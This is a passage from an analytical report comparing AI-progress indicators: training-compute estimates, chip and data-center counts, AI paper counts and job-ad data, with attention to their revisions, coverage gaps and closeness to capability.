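If training compute grows fivefold a year, a twelvefold difference equals about a year and a half of growth. The real uncertainty is smaller because the errors partly offset each other. The higher speed requires less precise arithmetic, and developers may achieve a smaller share of it. Epoch AI notes that its starting point could mean either 50% of the lower speed or 25% of the higher one, which are equal. The remaining uncertainty is mainly the twofold range in price, which is still larger than the 55% revision to the AI Index.

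Forecasters also have to predict how much more computing a dollar will buy in future. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that performance per dollar would improve 1.3-fold a year. Its November 2026 dashboard shows 1.49-fold annual growth since 2023, based on what buyers actually spent. Over five years, the higher rate would give about twice as much computing for the same money as the lower one. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

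On current averages, costs grow 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of fivefold. Epoch AI attributes only 40–48% of the growth in training compute to the use of more chips. Most of the rest comes from better chips and longer training runs.

Finally, money takes time to become compute. Epoch AI estimates that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years, so a funding round that pays for one in 2026 may not affect any model until 2028. A forecaster who assumes that each year's investment adds compute in the same year will expect the results too early.

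### Forecasting questions that depend on a published total

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets need a published number to decide who was right, so later revisions to an investment total can change the answer. Suppose a question asks whether private AI investment in 2022 exceeded $100 billion, according to the AI Index. The answer is no based on the 2023 edition, which reports $91.9 billion, but yes based on the 2024 edition, which reports $103.4 billion. The answer for 2023 also changes from no to yes, because the figure rises from $96.0 billion in the 2024 edition to $104.3 billion in the 2025 edition.

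A question on whether investment grew in 2023 would resolve as yes if it compared the first figure published for each year, but as no if it took both figures from any single edition. A question on how many rounds exceeded $1 billion in 2022 would have resolved at six using the 2023 edition, including the faulty records for Uali and Idience.

Question writers can avoid most disputes by specifying the database, the exact series, the currency, the edition and whether corrections count. Using the first published figure settles the question sooner, but it rewards forecasters for predicting what the database will have recorded by then, including its gaps and mistakes. Waiting two years gives a better measure of investment, though the forecast may no longer be useful by then.

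## Are compute data a better indicator?

Forecasters who use data on computing power don't have to estimate it from dollars. Analysts publish estimates of the training compute of individual models, the number of AI chips sold and the power capacity of data centers. All of these are more directly related to capability than a funding round is. But the leading developers disclose less than they used to, and most of the published figures come from one organization, Epoch AI.

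### How to estimate a model's training compute

Some developers report the number of operations directly. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the guide to its model database, describes two main methods for estimating the number when a developer doesn't report it.

The preferred method counts the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Therefore:

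training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong forum discussion, puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 at 37 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) and 15 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This figure covers the initial training on text but not the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for good answers.

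The other method starts from the hardware. OpenAI reported using Nvidia V100 chips for roughly 2,500 chip-days to train the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and Epoch AI assumes that training achieved 30% of that speed:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

Both the precision and the 30% are assumptions. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of the top speed, and at 50% the estimate would be two thirds higher.

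Epoch AI labels each record with its level of uncertainty. The last column of the table converts the error into time, using Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Label | 90% interval | Growth equal to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 8 months |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 17 months |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 26 months |

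Even the narrowest interval is wider than the 55% revision to the AI Index's investment figure for 2021. Many "confident" records are probably much more accurate than the label suggests, because the group includes figures that developers reported themselves. Errors partly cancel in a trend fitted to dozens of models, but not in a comparison of two leading models, and Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate.

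When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models with known compute and finds the amount of compute that matches the new model's score. Epoch AI warns users to exclude these estimates when they study how compute relates to benchmark scores, since the method already assumes that the two are related.

### Counting chips and data centers

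Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chips estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing the company's AI revenue by the average price of each type of chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, 8% above Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, 15% below his figure. The Hopper comparison isn't a fully independent check, because Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions partly to fit Huang's number.

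Estimates for other chips are rougher. Epoch AI estimates sales of Google's TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design and supply them, and takes its figures for Huawei's sales from outside analysts. Chip data therefore also depend on financial data, but mostly on the published accounts of a few listed companies rather than on news about thousands of start-ups.

Epoch AI measures the combined capacity of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed. Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's data to report a world total of 17.1 million, which has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI has since reported on its *Data Insights* page (October 2026) that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. Extending the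 3.3-fold trend for three more years could then overestimate total capacity by a factor of up to 2.3.

For data centers, Epoch AI studies satellite images, building permits and company statements. AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites have visible cooling equipment outside, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers uses it to estimate the power available for computing:

computing power supply = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

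At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and its model put their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in a permit document implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are less exact, but Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It then infers the number of chips from the power supply and what the owner was buying at the time.

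### The largest models are missing

Venture databases tend to miss small funding rounds. In compute databases, the models with no compute figure are often the most capable, and that gap is worse for forecasting.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compiled records on 62 important AI systems. Compute estimates existed for all 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. None of the sample's closed models from 2026 had an estimate. METR's time horizons covered 26 systems, all closed, and only seven of those also had a compute estimate. The sample is incomplete, but it includes many of the models that forecasters care about most.

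AI developers have been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores them out of 100 on how much they reveal, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects they were most secretive about. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and from newly rated companies such as xAI.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoids this problem by applying the same 24 criteria to 41 releases of models with public weights. Only two releases fully met the criterion for reporting the compute used in the final training run. Between successive versions of the same model family, there were ten cases where the later version stopped meeting a compute criterion and six where it started meeting one. The criteria are strict, and some reports that failed them still gave enough detail for a rough estimate of compute.

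Less prominent models are no better documented. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) examined 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found the training time for 3.4% of them and the number of chips for 7.9%.

Missing data can also create a false trend. According to Stanford HAI, reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped reporting theirs. Anyone who charts the reported figures might conclude that models have stopped growing.

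Chip data have better coverage because few companies design AI chips. The data-center database is less complete. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It misses many small sites, and even at well-documented sites, the tenants and their shares of the chips are often secret.

### What counts as a notable model, and as training

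AI labels caused large differences between investment totals, and compute data have a similar problem. Stanford HAI takes its count of "notable" models from Epoch AI, whose staff choose them by hand. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* counted a model as highly cited if it had over 1,000 citations, but the current rules, in *Inclusion*, require over 5,000. A model can also qualify through its performance, number of users, historical importance or training cost. This cost must exceed $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater, so the threshold rises as leading models get more expensive.

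Stanford HAI counted 98 notable models for 2024 and 95 for 2025, but this drop is not evidence of a slowdown. The rising cost threshold could explain a difference that small, and so could late additions, since Epoch AI may take months to add less prominent models.

The definition of "frontier" changed too. Epoch AI's *Large-scale AI models* once applied the term to models in the top five by training compute when they were released, but Epoch AI's *AI models* page now includes the top ten. A trend line for the top ten will usually be lower than one for the top five, even if no developer has changed its plans.

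It is also increasingly unclear which compute to count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning and other training that follows the initial run on text. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included. A chart of final training runs would therefore show a decline while OpenAI's total research compute was growing. Epoch AI's database also has a separate column for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, so the column in which reinforcement learning is recorded may depend on how the developer describes it.

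Training compute leaves out the compute a model uses while answering, and reasoning models can improve their answers by working for longer. Using OpenAI's benchmark data, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford found that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to get the same gain as from 100 times as much compute at run time. Developers could increase reinforcement learning this much at first because they started from very little. If they can't keep doing this, more of the progress will have to come from models working for longer, and training compute will become a weaker indicator.

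Chip counts include the hardware that runs models, but they miss gains in how efficiently developers use it. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### How large are the corrections?

In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. It had inferred the higher number from one large project and revised it after incorporating Amazon's own figures. This 44% cut is larger than any first revision in the AI Index since 2022.

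Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, mostly because it now assumed that Google had switched to more powerful chips sooner. Its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%, and its estimate of their total cost by less than 3%. The previous cost estimate was therefore almost right, while the previous compute estimate was about a quarter too low.

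Epoch AI also found a bug that had made its estimate of Nvidia's chip sales too low. Fixing it pushed the estimate above Nvidia's disclosed total, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and got almost the same estimate as before. Epoch AI also once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, so its model gave 1.5 gigawatts for the site, which was impossible for a building of that size.

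These errors are about as large as those in investment data, but users can trace them more easily. Epoch AI publishes the size and cause of its main chip corrections, whereas Stanford HAI didn't explain most of the changes to its investment series.

### Does compute predict capability?

The idea that compute predicts AI progress comes from scaling laws. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that language models got steadily better at predicting text as parameters, data and compute increased. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers should increase parameters and data together. But these laws only describe text prediction, so they don't show how much better a larger model will be at a given task.

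Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the link on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *b* × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual,

where *y* is the share of questions a model gets right. They found *b* = 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

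Compute explained 32% of the differences in performance across all the models, but it mattered much more for the best ones. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in their last. Compute is therefore a strong guide to how good the best model can be, but a mediocre one for an arbitrary model.

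The result for the best models depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has never published. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute of top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. If the starting point is Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens with about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, then GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷, roughly ten times the amount that the LessWrong discussion implies. Under the lower estimate, compute grew about 500-fold. That would still be far larger than the gains from better algorithms, so the main conclusion probably holds, but compute's share would be smaller.

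The best evidence on time horizons is still the test by Whitfill and colleagues on two model families. Compute explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within those families, and 95% after they adjusted for models with an inefficient balance of parameters and data.

This evidence is much stronger than that for investment totals, which showed no clear relationship with yearly capability gains. But both studies fitted data from existing models, and neither tested whether compute improved forecasts of later ones. Mertens and colleagues' data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models were new.

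### How much progress comes from better algorithms?

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Analysts often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", so a model trained with twice the compute and twice the efficiency has four times the effective compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency from Epoch AI and from a paper by Gundlach and colleagues, along with a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The table adds figures from Whitfill and colleagues, and from Mertens and colleagues, who found a 7.5-fold gain between periods about 1.6 years apart.

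| Source | Efficiency gain a year | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8-fold | 39% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold | 41% |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5-fold | 44% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 44% |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 46% |

The shares are logarithmic and assume that training compute grows fivefold a year. On these estimates, a forecaster who looks only at compute misses about two fifths of what drives progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, also found gains that were higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

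The agreement may be less reassuring than it looks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some innovations save much more compute in large models than in small ones. If so, part of the measured improvement in algorithms comes from training larger models and would slow if compute growth slowed. Compute would then be a better indicator than the table suggests.

The compute needed to match an existing capability seems to fall faster. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the rate could be as high as 60-fold a year. A commenter on that post objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and the author accepted this as an important limitation.

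### Strong models trained cheaply

The Chinese models DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 were strong for their time, but each used 100 to 200 times less compute for its initial training than GPT-4.5, according to the LessWrong discussion. Large spending on compute can also produce disappointing models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

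Even models from the same company differ widely in how effectively they use compute. After accounting for compute and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. That gap equals more than two years of growth in training compute. Some of it reflects specialization, because a model built for programming may do badly on a general test.

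These cases rule out using compute to rank individual models. They are weaker evidence against using it to forecast frontier capabilities, because a company that learns to train efficiently can apply the same methods with more chips. Companies behind the frontier can also save compute by learning from models that others paid to develop.

### Which figures arrive first?

Training compute data give almost no advance warning of AI progress. Epoch AI aims to add major models to its database within two weeks of release, and by then the first benchmark scores are usually available.

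Data centers give much more advance notice. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Satellite images can also reveal delays. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, a pause that a record of announced investments would not show. Epoch AI includes planned sites only after construction has started, so its data mostly reach two to three years ahead.

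Data-center capacity is the better indicator for the next one to three years because it measures computing power under construction. Funding news can arrive before site work begins and usually names the developer that will get the money, so it is more useful for forecasts beyond about three years and for new companies that haven't trained a model yet.

Forecasters who use compute data depend heavily on Epoch AI. Analysts can compare investment totals from at least five providers, but Stanford HAI and Our World in Data both republish Epoch AI's compute figures, so an error in those figures appears in all three sources. The research firm SemiAnalysis has its own data-center model but, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, sells it to companies rather than publishing it. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis also disagree on basic facts. Data Center Richness'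 *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

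## Are publication and hiring data better indicators?

Publication and hiring data are worse than compute data for forecasting AI capabilities. Universities write most AI papers but build few leading models, and most employers that advertise for AI skills want to use AI, not develop it. Both kinds of data do cover far more people and organizations than compute data, and they don't depend on one small research group.

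### How to count AI papers

Analysts identify AI papers mainly by keyword searches, subject tags, or trained classifiers. Keyword searches, like those used to find AI companies, miss papers that use other terms. Subject tags depend on the field that an author or a database has assigned to a paper. A trained classifier learns from labeled examples to judge from a paper's text, usually the title and abstract, whether it is about AI.

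Stanford HAI has changed how it combines these methods. For the 2023 AI Index, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) merged six collections of papers, then applied a trained classifier to those in English and a keyword list to those in Chinese. Since 2025, Stanford HAI has used OpenAlex, an open catalog of research. It takes the English-language papers that OpenAlex tags as computer science and uses software to compare their titles and abstracts with a map of 15,000 topics.

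| AI Index edition | Source | Latest year | AI papers that year | Implied figure for the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CSET | 2021 | 496,010 | – |
| 2024 | CSET, new method | 2022 | 242,290 | about 240,000 |
| 2025 | OpenAlex | 2023 | 242,740 | about 203,000 |
| 2026 | OpenAlex | 2024 | 257,890 | about 243,000 |

The total for 2021 fell by about 256,000 papers, or roughly half, after CSET changed its sources and its way of classifying papers. Stanford HAI nevertheless told readers that the figures "differ slightly" from the previous edition. Preprints and theses seem to account for some of the drop. Stanford HAI's 2023 edition counts 65,210 papers in repositories such as arXiv, where researchers post preprints before peer review, and 29,880 theses. The 2024 edition shows only 5,070 preprints and 700 dissertations for 2022. CSET may have merged preprints with the published versions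 of the same papers. Whatever the reason, the count lost most of its preprints, where new AI methods usually appear first.

Long-run growth rates are more stable, as they are for investment. The number of AI papers grew about 2.5-fold from 2010 to 2021 according to the 2023 edition, and 2.7-fold according to the 2024 edition. Counts for subfields are much less stable. The 2023 edition counts 42,550 machine learning papers for 2021, while Stanford HAI's 2025 edition counts 183,780 for 2023. Combining the two editions would suggest that machine learning papers more than quadrupled in two years while AI papers as a whole fell by half.

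Narrower definitions give much lower totals. In *DeepSeek and the New Geopolitics of AI* (2025), Digital Science, the company behind one of the databases in CSET's collection, counted just over 57,000 AI papers for 2024, less than a quarter of Stanford HAI's figure. Stanford HAI's definition includes about two fifths of all computer science papers but excludes AI research that OpenAlex classifies under other fields, such as biology.

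### Who writes the papers

Academic institutions wrote 84.9% of AI papers in 2023, and industry wrote 7.1%. According to the 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and academia produced one. Paper counts therefore mostly measure activity at organizations that build few notable models.

Publication volume is also a poor guide to which countries lead in AI capabilities. India's share of AI papers in 2023 was 9.22%, slightly above the US share of 9.20%, though about a fifth of papers had no known country.

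Restricting the count to influential papers helps, but frontier companies have become more secretive. Industry-only papers fell from 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 to 7 of the top 100 for 2023, and joint papers by industry and academia fell from 35 to 25. Stanford HAI notes that many industrial labs are publishing less often or disclosing fewer details. These rankings can still change as citations accumulate, so they don't prove a lasting decline.

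A highly cited paper may also reveal little. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report was among the most-cited papers of 2023, but it left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its researchers wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI. If a company delays or withholds its most valuable results, its publication count can fall while its research speeds up.

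Forecasters who wait for papers can learn about an advance later than people who have tried the product. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the training method in any detail. The best-known public account of how to train such a model came four months later from a competitor, DeepSeek.

### Slow reviews and AI-written papers

Peer review delays publication by months. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required full papers for its 2025 meeting by mid-May, announced its decisions in September and met in December. DeepSeek posted its paper on training models to reason in January 2025, and the journal *Nature* published a reviewed version in September. Preprints avoid this delay but have not yet been through peer review.

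Databases then need time to catch up. Stanford HAI says it can take until the middle of a year to capture the previous year's publications, and its 2026 edition stops at 2024. Even then, the count for the latest year is unreliable. According to the 2025 edition, conferences published about 83,000 AI papers in 2023, or 34.3% of the total. The 2026 edition shows 62,030 for 2024, a quarter fewer. Stanford HAI suggests the count fell because OpenAlex hasn't yet matched some papers to a conference and still lists them as preprints. That is more plausible than a collapse in conference research, since NeurIPS received 38% more submissions in 2025 than in 2024.

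Researchers can now write papers faster with AI, which raises publication counts. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, estimated how common this is by measuring how often certain words appear in human and AI-generated text, then finding the mixture of the two that best matched the papers posted each month. They estimated that by September 2024, AI had modified up to 22% of the computer science papers in their sample. This figure includes human research that AI only polished.

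Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* that authors who appeared to use AI posted about a third more papers on arXiv than those who didn't. Some of this gap may exist because productive researchers adopt new tools sooner. But if a fifth of authors used AI and it did raise their output by a third, total output would rise by about 7%, more than the 6.3% growth that Stanford HAI reports for AI papers in 2024.

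Fully AI-generated papers still seem to have been rare in late 2025. Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned about 19,500 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. The company classified 1% of the papers and 21% of the peer reviews as fully AI-generated, according to *Nature*. If AI writes the reviews, acceptance by a conference is weaker evidence of a paper's quality. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review, because it was receiving so many, including AI-written ones.

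Some of the additional papers surely contain real discoveries, and faster research is itself a form of AI progress. But each paper adds one to the count, whether AI helped find a better training method or write another survey of an old one.

### How a job advertisement becomes an AI job

Hiring data could be useful because companies need researchers before they can produce results, and because job ads appear quickly. The AI Index gets its job-ad data from Lightcast, a labor-market data company. According to Cal State LA (2026), Lightcast collects ads from more than 220,000 websites and removes duplicates within a 60-day window. A job that an employer advertises again three months later may therefore count twice.

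Stanford HAI explains that a job ad counts as an AI job ad if it mentions any skill on Lightcast's AI list. The list includes "reinforcement learning" and "large language modeling", but also "servomotor", "interactive kiosk" and "Apache Spark", a general tool for processing large amounts of data. An ad for a technician to repair a factory's servomotors would therefore raise the AI total, as would an ad for an office assistant who knows Microsoft Copilot.

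The breakdown of US ads by skill shows how much this matters:

| Share of US job ads that mention | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI skill | 2.05% | 1.79% | 2.56% |
| A machine learning skill | 1.03% | 0.92% | 0.99% |
| A skill in the general "artificial intelligence" group | 0.61% | 0.94% | 1.70% |

Demand for machine learning skills, which are the closest to building models, was no higher in 2025 than in 2022. The growth came from the general group of AI skills, whose share nearly tripled. The figures come from three editions with somewhat different skill lists, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large contrast. Python, the main programming language for AI research, also became less common in AI ads, falling from 37% in 2022 to about 26% in 2025.

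Some terms spread only after the technology they describe appears. The number of US job ads mentioning "agentic AI" rose from 151 in 2024 to 16,541 in 2025. The increase is good evidence that employers had noticed AI agents, but it would not have helped anyone predict them.

### How job ads compare with official statistics

Lightcast says its data capture over 99% of US labor demand, based on a comparison with the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, the official monthly survey of US employers. However, the AI Index figures imply about 39 million US ads in 2022, when the official survey counted more than 75 million hires, so the 99% can't mean that nearly every hire had its own ad. One ad can fill several positions, and many people find work without one.

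Independent researchers have also found that online ads cover some jobs better than others. *Understanding Online Job Ads Data* (Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov, 2014) estimated that employers posted 60–70% of openings online, but 80–90% of those that required at least a bachelor's degree. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2018) compared data from Burning Glass, a predecessor of Lightcast, with official statistics. The Burning Glass data overrepresented computing and other skilled jobs, but did so fairly consistently over time, and their trends followed the official ones reasonably well.

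Lightcast's figure for AI's share of all job ads is therefore probably too high, but changes in that share are more reliable. These comparisons covered total vacancies, industries and occupations, however, and did not test how accurately Lightcast labels ads as AI jobs. US official statistics have no occupational category for AI researchers or engineers, so there is nothing to check Lightcast's AI share against.

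The older study also does not guarantee that today's data are stable, because Lightcast revises its past counts of job ads. In January 2026, Lightcast added new national sources, which raised the counts by about 40% for Belgium in 2025 and 30% for the Netherlands in both 2024 and 2025. An earlier change, described in Lightcast's *Changes to Volumes in the Global Postings within Talent Analyst*, raised Austria's count by 63% for 2021 but only 28% for 2024. These revisions are as large as the biggest ones in investment data.

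Lightcast's numbers don't always support its claim that year-over-year trends remain consistent. Brazil's count rose by about 30% for 2025, with no change listed for 2024, so its growth in 2025 must look much faster than before.

Adding ads also changes AI's share of the total. The 2025 AI Index put that share at 1.25% for the Netherlands in 2024, and the 2026 edition put it at 1.04% for 2025, an apparent fall of 17%. If none of the newly added ads were for AI jobs, the 2024 share would drop to about 0.96%, and the fall would become a rise of 8%.

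In November 2025, Lightcast also introduced a new model for recognizing skills in job ads in five European languages. Spain's AI share then rose from 1.24% to 3.31% between editions. The new model may explain part of that rise, but Sweden's share also doubled, and Swedish is not one of the five languages.

### The fall in AI job ads in 2023

According to Stanford HAI's *The 2024 AI Index Report* (2024), AI jobs fell from 2.0% of US job ads in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, the year GPT-4 was released. The next edition lowered the 2023 figure to 1.4%. A forecaster who relied on AI hiring would have expected progress to slow, as would one who relied on total private investment.

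Stanford HAI attributes the fall to leading AI firms posting fewer ads and a smaller share of those ads being for technical jobs. "Leading" here means that a firm recruits many people with AI skills. The full chapter names Amazon, Deloitte and Capital One, among others, and none of them had built a model to rival GPT-4.

A few large AI recruiters can change AI's share of national job ads even if other employers' demand for AI work stays the same. Suppose large AI recruiters place 50 of 1,000 ads, including 10 for AI jobs, and other employers place the remaining 950, also including 10 for AI jobs. AI's share is 2.0%. If the large recruiters cut their ads to 30, including 6 for AI jobs, the share falls to 16 out of 980, or 1.6%.

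Job ads and investment also failed as indicators for partly the same reason. Higher interest rates reduced start-up funding and led technology companies to cut costs, so the two indicators were not independent evidence of a slowdown.

### What LinkedIn profiles add

LinkedIn data describe people rather than job vacancies. LinkedIn counts a member as AI talent if they have listed at least two AI skills or have ever worked in an AI job. The count therefore includes people who left machine learning years ago and may miss researchers with empty profiles. LinkedIn doesn't test members' skills, so they can also list fashionable ones they don't have.

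LinkedIn's coverage varies by country. For the 2023 AI Index, Stanford HAI included only countries where LinkedIn covered at least 40% of the labor force, with an exception for India. China is missing from the 2025 edition's country list, so these data don't cover hiring at DeepSeek or Moonshot. A validation study by the World Bank and LinkedIn (Zhu, Fritzler and Orlowski, 2018) compared LinkedIn profiles with official statistics and found the best coverage in richer countries and knowledge-intensive industries. LinkedIn is therefore more suitable for studying software engineers than the whole workforce, and AI workers probably make up a larger share of its members than of all workers.

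LinkedIn has changed its hiring measure as well. The older index compared AI hiring with its average level in 2016. On that measure, AI hiring in many countries peaked around 2020, then dropped and leveled off, so it gave no sign of the advances that followed. The newer measure shows growth over one year:

relative AI hiring growth = (AI hiring rate ÷ overall hiring rate this year) ÷ (the same ratio last year) − 1.

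This figure can rise even when companies hire no more AI specialists than before. If the AI hiring rate stays at 2% while the overall rate falls from 1.5% to 1.2%, the measure shows 25% growth. The US figure was 24.7% in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition and about 9% in the 2026 edition, so relative AI hiring was still growing, but more slowly.

### Counting staff at the frontier

Headcount at the leading developers is a much narrower measure. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, after training GPT-4. US employers posted roughly 800,000 AI job ads in 2022, so OpenAI could have doubled its staff that year without visibly affecting the total.

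By November 2023, OpenAI had about 770 employees. Its headcount had roughly doubled while AI's share of US job ads fell, so headcount was the better indicator that year. But much of the growth followed ChatGPT's success and, as with investment, a forecaster would have needed to know in advance which company to watch.

Headcount works best for companies that do little besides AI. Alphabet has more than 180,000 employees, but that total is almost no help in estimating how many of them work on Gemini. The quality of employees also matters, and headcount doesn't measure it. Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up, raised $1 billion in September 2024 with about ten employees.

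Job ads miss some of the most important hires. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its models. Google hired Character.AI's founders and some of its researchers that August, and key staff of the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025. LinkedIn may eventually show these moves, but only if those hired update their profiles.

AI agents make headcount harder to interpret because research labor depends on how much each researcher gets done as well as on how many there are. If a company hires 20% more researchers and AI doubles what each one gets done, research labor grows to 2.4 times its previous level, but headcount rises only 20%. METR estimates that AI is probably responsible for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests that the gap between growth in headcount and growth in research labor may already be large.

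Hiring could even fall because AI is improving. Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% from 2024, and that a third of organizations expect AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year. Other causes, such as earlier overhiring, may also have contributed. If AI replaces more of this work, a drop in hiring could mean either that companies have lost interest in AI or that it works very well.

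### The four indicators compared

Compute is the best of the four indicators for forecasting capabilities, despite gaps in the data, and investment in individual developers helps with forecasts several years ahead. Publication data are better for tracking which topics academics study, and job ads for tracking how AI spreads through the economy.

| | Private investment | Compute | Publications | Hiring |
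|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Good for huge rounds, weaker for small ones. Omits what large technology companies spend on their own models | Good for chips, partial for data centers, poor for training runs of closed models | Good for academia, poor for unpublished company research | Good for online ads in rich countries. LinkedIn data omit China |
| **Classification** | Counts a company's whole round once it has the AI label | Fairly clear for chips, less so for what counts as training | Totals for the same year differ by a factor of two or more | One listed skill makes an ad "AI" |
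| **Revision** | First revisions of 0.5% to 34% in the AI Index | Corrections of up to 44% for one type of chip, usually with an explanation | A new method halved the total | National ad counts rose by up to 63% |
| **Delay** | Days for a large round, months for yearly totals | About two weeks after a model's release. Data centers are visible years ahead | Months for review, over a year for full totals | Days or weeks for ads, longer for profiles |
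| **Closeness to capability** | Weak for totals, better for individual developers | Strongest of the four, but misses better algorithms | Weak, because leading companies withhold key results | Weak for all AI jobs, moderate for staff at leading developers |
| **Ease of manipulation** | Cash is hard to fake. AI labels and conditional promises are easy to inflate | Chips and buildings are hard to fake. Training details are easy to withhold | Easy, especially with AI-written papers | Easy, since adding a skill to an ad or profile costs nothing |

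## What goes wrong in policy analysis that relies on investment figures?

Policy analysts use private investment totals to rank countries and to judge whether governments spend enough on AI. They most often compare the United States and China. The 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The ratio is a reasonable summary of the deals Quid recorded, but it is much less useful for comparing what the two countries spend on AI or how good their models are.

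### The United States and China

The ratio changes a great deal with the years, the database and the kind of company:

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
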